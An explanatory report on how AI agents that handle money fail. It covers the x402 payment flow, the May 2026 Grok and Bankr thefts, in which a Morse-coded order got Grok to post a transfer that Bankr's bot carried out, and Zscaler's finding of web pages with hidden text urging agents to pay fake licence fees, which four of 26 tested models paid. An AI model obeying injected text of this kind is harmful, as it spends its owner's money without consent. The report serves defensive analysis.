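# Prompt injection, software bugs, model changes and API changes as risks to AI agents that handle money

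## How an AI agent comes to control money and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions outside the conversation. When one of those tools sends payments, the agent can spend its owner's money. Software has traded shares and paid bills on its own for decades, but it followed fixed rules. An agent works from a request in ordinary language and any text it reads while carrying out that request. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, ranks such systems by how much a person still approves, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage funds without anyone checking the individual payments.

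In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents pay for purchases after the user approves each one, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. The company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*, 2026). The same week the payments firm Wirex (2026) announced Navoka, an agent with a bank account, debit card and cryptocurrency wallet separate from its owner's.

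Banks have been warier. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four large US banks let outside agents view customers' accounts but not move money. In November JPMorgan was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

### One purchase, step by step

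Suppose the owner of a café asks her agent for last month's wholesale coffee prices and tells it to spend no more than $5 on the data. The agent finds a seller that charges through x402, a protocol for paying per request. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402, and a Linux Foundation body has run it since April 2026. The payment steps below follow Coinbase's documentation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop around those steps.

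1. The café owner types her request. She controls this text and not much of what follows.
2. The agent's software joins her request to the developer's standing instructions and the results of any earlier steps, then passes everything to the model as one text. The developer controls the assembly. Strangers may have written some of the contents.
3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this address", and the agent's software carries it out. The company that trains and serves the model controls how it responds to a given text.
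4. The seller's server answers that the data costs money. The reply gives the price, the recipient and the accepted ways of paying, and the seller controls all of it.
5. Wallet software signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached. Whoever holds the signing key controls this step. That may be the owner, or a company that keeps the key for her.
6. The seller passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that first verifies it and then, once the seller has done the work, settles it. The facilitator and the payment network control settlement, which takes about a second.
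7. The seller's server returns the data with a confirmation of payment. The agent's software adds the result to the text, and the model writes a report for the café owner. What she learns about the purchase is whatever the model wrote, unless she checks the records herself.

The signature covers the amount, recipient, network and expiry time, so changing any of them afterwards invalidates it. It proves that the wallet agreed to those terms, but not that the café owner did. The money also moves before the data arrives. Coinbase runs a catalogue of paid services for agents and tells buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement. A listing means that the service has settled a payment, not that its answers are correct.

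The IMF's 2026 note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, by Sonja Davidovic and Hervé Tourpe, divides a payment into three layers: intent, authorisation and settlement. Model output is probabilistic, so the same request can produce different results, but payment systems have to be deterministic. If a wrong intent reaches the authorisation and settlement layers in valid form, the payment goes through like any other.

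### Which payments an owner can take back

The café owner's chance of recovering her money depends on how the agent got access to it, and is best if the agent pays by card. She can give the agent her card number, or the card network can issue a token, a substitute number that hides the real one. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, reports that these tokens can carry spending limits, and that the payment company Stripe issues single-use virtual cards for the exact price of a purchase.

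US law typically caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments at 50 dollars, and for unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers at up to 500, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. But a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). An agent that exceeded its orders arguably had such authority. The owner can still dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

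Bank transfers leave the consumer worse off. An agent can reach an account through the owner's login or through the bank's API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use the bank's services. Under the US rule on electronic transfers, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless she had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Goodwin applies this rule to agents too. CBA, a trade group of American banks, says more cautiously that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". An order for a business payment or wire generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Instant payments are final even if sent by mistake, and Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment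 transaction to the incorrect account* warns members that money sent to a wrong account number may be lost.

Cryptocurrency payments offer buyers the least recourse. Under x402's two main payment schemes, a settled payment is irreversible and there are no chargebacks, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new transfer. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, works the same way for single charges. MPP also has sessions, in which the buyer deposits a sum, the seller claims what the buyer uses, and the rest is returned automatically, according to MPP's *Refunds*. This protects the unspent deposit, but not money the seller has already claimed for bad data.

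### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The agent's software combines the café owner's words, the developer's rules and a stranger's web page into one text. Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands in SQL, the standard database language, into ordinary form fields, and the database ran them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

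In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, David C argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Developers can put separators around untrusted passages and train models to give priority to the developer's instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but they do not create a separation inside the model. Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness, noting that the model processes the separators and everything between them as a single sequence, and that hostile text can imitate trusted text and draw the model's attention away from the real instructions.

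This makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text from someone other than the owner that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in a page, message or document that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them manipulates into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem in language models, and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, including any that can pay people from its wallet.

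The statement also relays a rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. This rule is hard to follow when shopping, because an agent has to read the seller's page to buy anything, and under x402 the seller's message sets the price and the recipient. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still pay an inflated price, because the price is data.

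### Four sources of failure

Hostile input is text or data that someone plants to make the agent pay, as in the Bankr theft of May 2026. Prompt injection is the best-known form, but an attack does not have to contain an instruction. Arvinte reports that payment executives have seen agents buy from fake shops that never deliver.

Faults can arise in any of the software the owner runs around the model, including code libraries from other companies. Coinbase's help pages for x402 list several that don't involve an attacker. The setting that chooses between test money and real money defaults to real money. When settlement is slow, the facilitator returns a "pending" status, and a program that mistakes this for a failure and creates a new payment can charge the buyer twice. Coinbase also withdrew one payment scheme from its library for sellers because the code could accept a buyer's payment without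 paying the seller.

A model behaviour change is a change in what the agent does because someone replaced the model, updated it or served it differently. Suppose the café owner tested her agent with a model that stopped to ask whenever two sellers quoted different prices. Its replacement might pick a seller without asking, even though her code and tools hadn't changed.

Upstream API changes come from outside services that the agent's owner does not control. Some cause an error. For example, versions 1 and 2 of x402 put payment details under different names, so a buyer and seller on different versions get an error. Other changes cause a silent failure, which is a well-formed but wrong result with no error message. This can happen if a price service switches from dollars per kilo to dollars per pound and keeps the same field name.

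Three questions help to sort these sources.

| Source | Is there an attacker? | Did the owner change anything? | Does an error appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Yes | No | Rarely, since the payment itself is valid |
| Fault in the agent's own software | No | Usually, at some earlier point | Sometimes |
| Model behaviour change | No | Only if the owner chose the new model | Rarely |
| Upstream API change | Usually not | No | Sometimes |

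The questions matter because common safeguards depend on the answers. Filters look for an attacker's text, tests before release run when the owner changes something, and alarms and automatic retries start only after an error. The switch from kilos to pounds triggers none of them. A real case can also fit more than one row, for example when an attacker exploits an ordinary bug.

### What two published lists leave out

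Mao and colleagues organise their survey around five dimensions: agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Within these they trace twelve routes by which trouble in one part of a system causes harm in another. Their distinctions are useful because false data that misleads the model's reasoning needs a different remedy from a tool that alters the payment after the model has reasoned correctly.

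But the twelve routes are all attacks because of the method used to identify them. The researchers listed the layers of an agent system and, for each ordered pair, asked whether a compromise of one layer could harm the other while bypassing its defences. That question leaves out updates made without harmful intent. The survey mentions accidents only briefly, noting that an agent may reason correctly and still issue a wrong transaction because of an encoding or unit-conversion error. It covers model changes as backdoors planted in training data, and bad outside data mostly as compromised tools or manipulated price feeds. It also largely excludes cards and bank transfers.

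Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, come at the problem from the other side. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one tool response changed, so that the injected fault explains the difference. They test twelve fault types, with ten scenarios for each:

- Tool execution: a timeout, a server error, a refused permission, a renamed or missing field.
- Data quality: stale data, contradictory data, an answer to a different question, an empty result.
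- Security: a hidden instruction in a response, a poisoned tool description, a fabricated fact, an instruction to send user data to an attacker.

Across five agent set-ups, the average pass rate was 92% on tool-execution faults, 92% on security faults and 47.5% on data-quality faults. Most of the models were small or already old, among them GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. The gap between loud and silent faults is more interesting, but it should also be read with some caution because Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and call the finding a hypothesis.

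AgentCheck handles accidents in outside services well, while the survey covers them in little depth. But AgentCheck places faults only in a tool's response or description, and it keeps the model and the agent's code fixed throughout a comparison, so its list of faults leaves out a provider's routine model update. The survey's list leaves this out too.

### Unanticipated failures and limits on loss

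Prompt injection is a well-known risk. The term dates from 2022, and the software security group OWASP ranks it first among threats to applications built on language models. But an agent's owner may not know which page, wording or tool the next attack will use. David C warns against relying on blocking known phrases for this reason, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Similarly, developers know that upstream services change, but few know which field will change next week.

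It makes most sense to call a failure "unanticipated" relative to a particular safeguard, when the safeguard's designers did not build for the failure's cause or the route it took. AgentCheck's retry test shows that a safeguard can help with one kind of failure and not another. Automatically repeating failed calls raised the weakest agent's passes on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but did not help on stale data, where passes went from 4 to 3. If the call is a payment that is still pending, a retry that creates a new payment can itself cause a loss.

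A retry is a named-risk safeguard, which protects against one expected cause of loss. An outcome limit caps the loss whatever the cause. For example, a parent who sends a child to buy milk with a debit card can warn him about pickpockets, but the warning helps only against pickpockets. If the parent gives him a 20-dollar note instead, the most the parent can lose is 20 dollars, whether a thief takes the note, the child drops it or spends it on sweets, or the shop has raised its prices. The limit does not guarantee that the child brings home any milk, and five errands a day with a new note each time put 100 dollars at risk.

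The limit also has to be enforced where the model's output cannot change it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, recommends fixed controls on tools and permitted actions outside the agent's reasoning loop, where manipulated text cannot override them. The café owner's 5-dollar limit lacks this protection because she typed it into her request, so the model receives it as text alongside the seller's. If the wallet holds 500 dollars and nothing else restricts it, all 500 dollars are at risk.

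## The Grok and Bankr thefts of May 2026

Bankr is a cryptocurrency trading service that takes orders in ordinary language. Users can ask its bot on the social network X to swap one currency for another or send some to a friend, and the bot makes the trade or payment from the user's wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers publicly on X when people tag it. On 4 May 2026 someone got Grok to post a payment order addressed to Bankr's bot, and the bot sent that person 3 billion DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, from a wallet belonging to Grok's account. About two weeks later an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and it is still unclear how.

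### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

xAI did not open the wallet. Bankr creates one automatically for every X account that interacts with its bot, and Grok's account had done so. Privy, the company that supplies the wallets, describes them as server wallets, which come into existence as soon as someone writes to the bot and which the user does not have to manage. Bankr's rule is that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

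The wallet had money in it because of a token launched in March 2025. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), a user asked Grok to name a new token, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator, so it earned a share of the trading fees. Within three days, DRB had a total market value of $38 million.

The first theft happened on the day of the launch, 7 March 2025, when a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) from those fees. Bankr's co-founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, then announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok. The fees kept coming, and Grok's wallet soon collected over $600,000 more. Nobody at xAI had said what should happen to the money, though 0xDeployer suggested using it to buy and destroy DRB tokens. No owner was looking after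 the wallet, and its main protection was the rule that Bankr's bot ignored Grok.

### The transfer of 4 May

The attacker later deleted the message that started the theft, so the fullest account, CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), relies on other people's posts and the public record of the transaction.

Bankr had issued club memberships as NFTs, unique tokens recorded on a blockchain, and a wallet that held one could do more through Bankr's bot. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker found a membership token in a wallet associated with Grok before the attack. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, however, the attacker gave Grok's wallet the token as a gift, which switched on the wallet's full transfer powers. Blockchain records should show which version is right, but the two accounts do not settle it.

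If the token was a gift, Bankr's design let a stranger give Grok's wallet new permissions, because anyone can normally send a token to any wallet address without the recipient's consent. This is dangerous when the stranger can also give orders in the recipient's name. A security review that checked only whether users could increase their own permissions would have missed it. If the token was already there, the attacker merely noticed that Grok's wallet had permissions nobody at xAI was using. CryptoSlate recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new abilities, which would cover both cases, provided that somebody is responsible for the wallet.

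The attacker then posted a message for Grok with the payment order in Morse code, possibly broken up with other formatting tricks. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English, tagging Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the account that owned the wallet and sent the tokens. The attacker did not need the wallet's private key, the secret number used to sign its transactions.

The Morse code could help the order get past any filter that checked what people sent to Grok, but the order was no longer in Morse code when it reached Bankr. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation* reproduces a copy of Bankr's documentation, which describes a security layer that screens every transaction for prompt injection, among other things. The copy is undated, so that layer may not have existed on 4 May. If it did, there was little for it to detect, because Bankr received a short, clear order from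 the wallet's own account.

### What the theft cost

Estimates of the loss differ slightly, probably because they price a volatile token at different moments. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, puts it at $150,000 to $200,000, and CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The blockchain security firm SlowMist estimated about $174,570, according to CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

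0xDeployer said that 80% of the money had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. CryptoRank puts the recovered share at 80 to 88%, in ether and USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. That left about $21,000 to $35,000 missing, by SlowMist's valuation. CryptoRank and CryptoSlate describe the missing part as an informal bug bounty, like the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws.

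A group called the DRB Task Force rejected this description, calling the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, most of the money came back because this attacker was traceable, and the victim of a more careful thief could not expect the same. CryptoSlate points out that the recovery depended on what people did after the transfer, and that limits set beforehand could have reduced the loss.

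### One agent's output as another agent's authority

Bankr's rule that the X account controls the wallet works reasonably well for people, because the owner of an account probably wrote its posts unless a thief has the password. The rule fails for Grok because Grok posts text that strangers ask for. xAI had the password, but anyone on X could try to get Grok to post a particular sentence. Bankr's bot matched the account to the wallet correctly, but it had no means of detecting whether anyone at xAI wanted to send 3 billion tokens to a stranger, and it did not request confirmation. According to CryptoRank's summary, SlowMist also blamed weak permissions and a failure to verify identity and intent.

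Grok had no payment tool of its own. Decoding a puzzle is an ordinary task for a chatbot, and Grok's answer became a payment only because software from another company, Bankr, was monitoring for it. Both Grok and Bankr's bot were confused deputies, as described in the previous section, because the attacker used Grok's account to give the order and Bankr's bot to carry it out.

In principle, either xAI or Bankr could have stopped the attack. CryptoSlate suggests that a chatbot's operator could check decoded text before publishing it and remove anything that looks like a command to another tool. But to do this well, xAI would need to know which bots on X respond to which tags, and anyone can launch a new one. Bankr was in a much better position to stop the attack because it had created Grok's wallet, knew which posts its bot would act on, and had seen the same trick work fourteen months earlier.

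### The safeguard that a rewrite dropped

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent was hardcoded to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr later rewrote the agent completely and did not include this protection.

The theft therefore required both hostile input and a fault in the agent's own software, which appear in separate rows of the earlier table of failures. The fault was a regression, meaning that the new version got something wrong that the old one got right. Bankr introduced it while changing its code, before the attacker sent anything, and the prompt injection would have failed against the old version.

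Ordinary tests are bad at finding this kind of regression because programmers mostly test whether software does what it should. A test of a payment bot might order it to send $5 to a friend and check that $5 arrives. A bot that has lost its block on Grok would still pass this and every similar test, since losing the block only makes it obey orders it used to refuse.

To catch the problem, a programmer would have to write a test that sends an order from Grok's account and fails if any money moves. The programmer would need to remember the theft of March 2025 or have read a record of it. Even if the old version had such a test, the rewrite could have removed it, since programmers often delete tests that depend on old code when they delete the code. Some teams also check a rewrite by feeding it recorded messages and comparing its behaviour with the old version's. That would expose the problem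 only if the recording included orders from Grok that the old version had ignored.

Daily use would not have revealed the missing refusal either. Customers complain when a feature disappears, but the only people who benefit from a missing refusal are those whose requests the software used to refuse, and they have no reason to report it. The error logs also stay empty, because each payment is valid.

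A better habit is to turn every past incident into a permanent test of the outcome, kept separate from the code. After March 2025, the test could have been "no post by Grok moves money". It would have applied to both the old agent and the new one, regardless of how each worked internally.

Even with the block in place, Bankr's protection would have been narrow, because the block named only one account. Another chatbot that had a Bankr wallet and repeated strangers' text on X would have needed its own block.

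### The theft from 14 wallets

Bankr announced the second theft on 19 May 2026, saying it had identified an attacker who had accessed 14 wallets and that it would reimburse all losses. It halted swaps, transfers and token launches while it investigated, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). The entrepreneur Austen Allred lost the ether in a wallet connected to an AI assistant project. The thief left Allred's memecoins, which are tokens that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble.

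Nobody has confirmed the total losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $170,000. The larger figure in circulation, $440,000, is the amount that Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, found in three addresses linked to the attacker. It doesn't measure the victims' losses, because some of that money may have come from elsewhere and the attacker may already have moved other money out. Bitcoinist also mentions users who reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If that is true and the total was only $170,000, the other 13 wallets lost $20,000 between them. That is possible, but the $170,000 estimate could also be too low.

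News reports, relying on Yu Xian, mostly explained the theft as a repeat of the one on 4 May, in which the attacker exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But Yu Xian's post of 20 May, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes this explanation to a reply from Bankr's bot account. Bankr's team makes its announcements from the same account, so a person may have written the reply. A language model may also have generated it when a user asked what had happened, and the model could easily have described the theft of 4 May, which the crypto press had covered widely by then. The Merkle adds that the attacker used encodings such as Morse code, a detail that matches the first theft suspiciously well.

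The popular explanation is doubtful for two other reasons. Under Bankr's rule, a post by Grok can trigger spending only from Grok's own wallet. To empty Allred's wallet through X, an attacker would need an order from Allred's account or some further flaw that let one account spend another's money. Bankr had also introduced a stronger block on Grok after 4 May, which must have failed within about two weeks if the popular explanation is right.

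Allred saw no sign that anyone else had logged into the account, and Bitcoinist takes this to mean that the attacker got the private keys some other way. But an order given through X would not require a login to Bankr either, so this is weaker evidence of stolen keys than it seems. The company's advice to victims is stronger evidence. It told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device, move any remaining tokens there and check their computers for malware. Victims would need to do that if someone had their keys, whereas fixing the bot would be enough if someone had only tricked it. Still, the company might have given the same advice as a precaution if it did not yet know the cause.

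Another possibility is that the attacker broke into the system that signs transactions. Bankr says it does not hold the keys to users' wallets, but its bot can trade while users are asleep, so its software must have some standing way to obtain signatures. Someone who stole that access could reach many unrelated wallets without fooling a language model. That would explain a theft from 14 wallets better than a trick played on Grok would, but it does not explain why the attacker stopped at 14. No public evidence confirms this hypothesis.

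Bankr promised further updates when it announced the theft, but it does not appear to have published an official post-mortem, so the cause is best treated as unknown.

### Would Bankr's fixes have stopped either theft?

After 4 May, 0xDeployer announced the stronger block on Grok and pointed users to three other controls. Users could limit an API key (the password that a program uses to reach Bankr) to certain internet addresses, restrict what a key was allowed to do, or turn off the bot's response to X replies for their own account. CryptoSlate says these controls were already available, while BeInCrypto describes them as new, but both describe them as optional.

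Bankr's later document *Protecting Your Account* lists limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per 24 hours, both on by default, and an optional list of permitted recipients. Bankr also now calls the original club NFTs commemorative collectibles that do not grant membership. According to HivemindOS's copy of the documentation, the bot silently ignores X posts from people outside the club. None of these documents shows when the changes took effect, so it is unclear whether any applied on 19 May.

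| Control | On by default? | Effect on the theft of 4 May | Effect on the theft of 19 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger block on Grok | Yes | Stops it | None, unless the attacker used Grok, in which case the block failed |
| Switch that turns off orders from X replies | No | Stops it if the owner uses the switch | Helps only if the orders came through X |
| Internet address list for API keys | No | None, since the order came through X | Helps only if the attacker used a stolen API key |
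| Restricted API keys | Not at first | None, since the order came through X | Helps only if the attacker used a stolen API key |
| Club NFTs no longer grant membership | Yes | Stops it if the wallet has no paid membership | Probably none |
| $500 limits | Yes, in later documents | Cuts the loss to $500 a day | Cuts the loss to $7,000 a day, unless the attacker bypassed Bankr |
| List of permitted recipients | No | Stops it if the owner uses the list | Stops it if owners use the list, unless the attacker bypassed Bankr |

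The defaults matter more than usual here because Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI, as 0xDeployer acknowledged. Bankr had created the wallet automatically, without xAI asking for it, so nobody was going to log in and use opt-in controls such as turning off orders from X or listing permitted recipients. Of the measures announced straight after the theft, only the block on Grok would have protected that wallet, and it was a new version of the safeguard that Bankr had already lost once.

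Bankr did eventually change another default, the setting that makes an API key read-only. A read-only key can look up balances but not move money. In an older Bankr safety guide, the setting is off unless the user turns it on, but in a later version it is on for new keys. This would help a user whose key leaked, but it doesn't affect orders that arrive through X.

The $500 limits would have made the biggest difference on 4 May. The transfer was worth about 350 times as much, so a limit would have stopped it whether or not anyone remembered to block Grok. When a limit is on, Bankr also rejects any transaction whose dollar value it cannot work out, so transfers of obscure tokens like DRB cannot bypass the limit. Even with the limits, an attacker who repeated the trick daily could have taken $15,000 in a month if nobody noticed.

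Whether Bankr's limits could have reduced the losses on 19 May depends on how the attacker moved the money, which remains unexplained. Bankr enforces its limits when its own system sends transactions to the blockchain. If the attacker's orders went through that system, the 14 wallets could have lost at most $7,000 in a day, assuming the default settings. A thief with the private keys could have signed transactions elsewhere, where the limits would not have applied. If the report of a $150,000 loss from one wallet is accurate, either the limits did not exist yet, the owner had raised or disabled them, or the attacker got around them.

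## Websites that tell AI agents to make small payments

The theft from Grok's wallet was one transfer of about $174,000, large enough that strangers went looking for the thief. In mid-2026 the American security company Zscaler described websites whose operators wanted about three dollars at a time. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns. In one, the operator tries to get agents to pay for something worthless, and in the other, to convince them that a fake website is the real one.

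### The fake Python library

Programmers rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and a coding agent often has to look up how to install one or why it has stopped working. One site Zscaler found posed as the documentation for requests-secure-v2, a fake library for the programming language Python. The name resembles that of requests, a real and very popular library. The scam worked like this:

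1. The operator packed the page with phrases that programmers search for, such as the library's name and fixes for common errors, to push it up the search results.
2. An agent looking for help with the library opened the page, which looked like ordinary technical documentation.
3. The page also contained text that browsers do not show to people but that an agent reading the underlying page receives with everything else. This text described an error caused by a missing licence key and told the agent to fix it by buying a developer licence for $3.
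4. The operator repeated the offer in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may give these labels more weight than ordinary text.
5. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether to the operator's wallet.
6. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake key and displayed it.

The last step made the fraud hard to notice, because the agent received the key it paid for and had no error to report. The hidden text also gave a reason for paying that suited the agent's task, since programmers sometimes have to buy licences. An owner who opened the page to check would have seen the same fee, because the site showed the payment request to human visitors too.

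Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The account had ten repositories (code projects), each linked to a similar website. Their names suggest that the sites were meant to attract agents doing tasks such as booking restaurants, applying for visas and looking for limited-edition trainers. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the sites asked for small payments for purposes such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. The payment code on the library site had the heavy explanatory comments typical of AI-written code. If a model wrote it, each additional site probably cost the operator very little.

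### Why the operator asked for so little

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the company suspects the low prices, between $1 and $5, are deliberate. Payments that small are unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or make the agent's owner suspicious, and they fit within the spending limits people typically set for agents.

This is plausible, but Zscaler has no evidence of the operator's motive, and three dollars may simply be a believable price for a key for a minor library. At least one of the sites also charged more. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page that pressed agents to buy running shoes for $45. The page contained hidden text, disguised as a system override, warning that the agent would fail a test if it did not buy immediately. The same web address appears in Zscaler's list, so the operator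 had probably been active for months and had tried more than one price.

Unit 42 also found a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Bankr's default limit of $500 would stop that payment, as would most limits an owner might choose. The $3 licence payment is below all of these limits, but a scammer would need about 58,000 such payments to match the theft from Grok's wallet.

### Four of 26 models paid

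Zscaler tested whether the library site could fool an agent by building one that could browse the web and make payments, and running it in a sealed environment without real money. The agent's standing instructions were to help developers with coding problems, work independently and choose its own tools. They did not mention when to pay or when to ask first, and Zscaler set no spending limit. Zscaler tried 26 language models in this agent, and four paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

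Four in 26 is about 15%, but that is not the chance that a real agent would pay, because Zscaler used only one set of standing instructions. An agent told to ask before every purchase, or one told to clear every error without bothering its owner, might have behaved differently.

Zscaler also gives a single verdict for each model without reporting how many times it ran the test. Repeated tests matter because agents are inconsistent. When the security company F-Secure sent its own shopping agent to a simulated marketplace several times with the same request, the agent sometimes completed the purchase and sometimes stopped halfway or added too many items. A model that pays on one visit in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test, so some of the 22 models that did not pay might pay if tested again.

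It is also unclear how much the hidden text influenced the decision to pay. The visible page asked for the same fee, so an agent could have paid because that page fooled it, as an ordinary fake shop might. Repeating the test without the hidden text would distinguish between the two explanations, but Zscaler does not report doing so. This matters to anyone planning to filter out hidden text, because the filter would leave the visible request for payment in place.

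The results do not establish whether newer models would also pay. Both Llama models date from 2024, and developers have trained later models to resist this kind of attack. But Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, also paid.

The results of the second campaign are another reason not to sort models into safe and unsafe. Its operator imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and hid instructions for models to rank the fake site as the official one. When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site alongside the fake, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was given other web pages as well, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given only the fake. Neither model was among the four that paid for the licence.

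### Whether anyone lost money

Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency wallet on the library site had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for. SC Media confirms that none was for 0.0012 ether. Zscaler guesses that the operator had used the wallet in earlier scams. The money may have come from people rather than agents.

So no agent is known to have paid this site outside Zscaler's test. Some payments may have gone unnoticed, because the site also took cards, and outsiders cannot look up card payments as they can blockchain transfers. The other nine sites may also have used other wallets.

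Several summaries go further than this. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an entry in the register that also lists the Grok theft. According to its AI-generated description, the campaigns caused financial losses and the harm was "realized, not just potential". The headline of Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026) gives a similar impression. The OECD register distinguishes incidents from hazards, and on the published evidence the campaigns were a hazard.

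Zscaler contributed to the confusion by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". It sells products that detect such pages, so it benefits if customers find the threat alarming. But it also published the detail about the wallet, which is the best evidence against the claim of real-world impact.

### How common hidden instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues made the most careful count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot from the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so they checked the matches and were left with 9,676 pages containing real instructions to AI systems, or about eight in every million. Searches on two other services brought the total to 15,387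 instructions on 11,722 pages.

Few of these instructions resemble the licence scam. The largest group contains 8,894 instructions meant to spoil a model's output, for instance by making it return random numbers. There are 4,093 meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 meant to expose bots. An instruction can count in more than one group. Only 13 are meant to steal data, and the researchers' list of purposes has no category for payments.

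The count is a minimum. A search for known phrases finds "ignore all previous instructions", but it probably misses scam text that presents a payment as the normal way to fix an error, which is the kind that matters most here. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a site can show one page to the archive's crawler and another to an agent.

Unit 42 classed 6.2% of the hidden instructions it detected as attempts at unauthorised transactions, but it did not publish the total, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of sites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes two payment attempts among ten examples from the security company Forcepoint, and gives no evidence that either made any money. One of the two is the $5,000 PayPal instruction that Unit 42 had already reported. The running-shoe site also appears twice, so these reports may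 be repeatedly describing a fairly small group of pages.

Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages meant to keep AI agents away. But malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google does not give the underlying numbers. It expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow.

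A model may not follow a planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, each in four formats. Given plain text, the models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8%. With the page's original code the rate was 1.1%, partly because the code shows that a passage is hidden and partly because some models failed on such long inputs. In six runs a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. Because the models were summarising pages rather than spending money, these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would pay.

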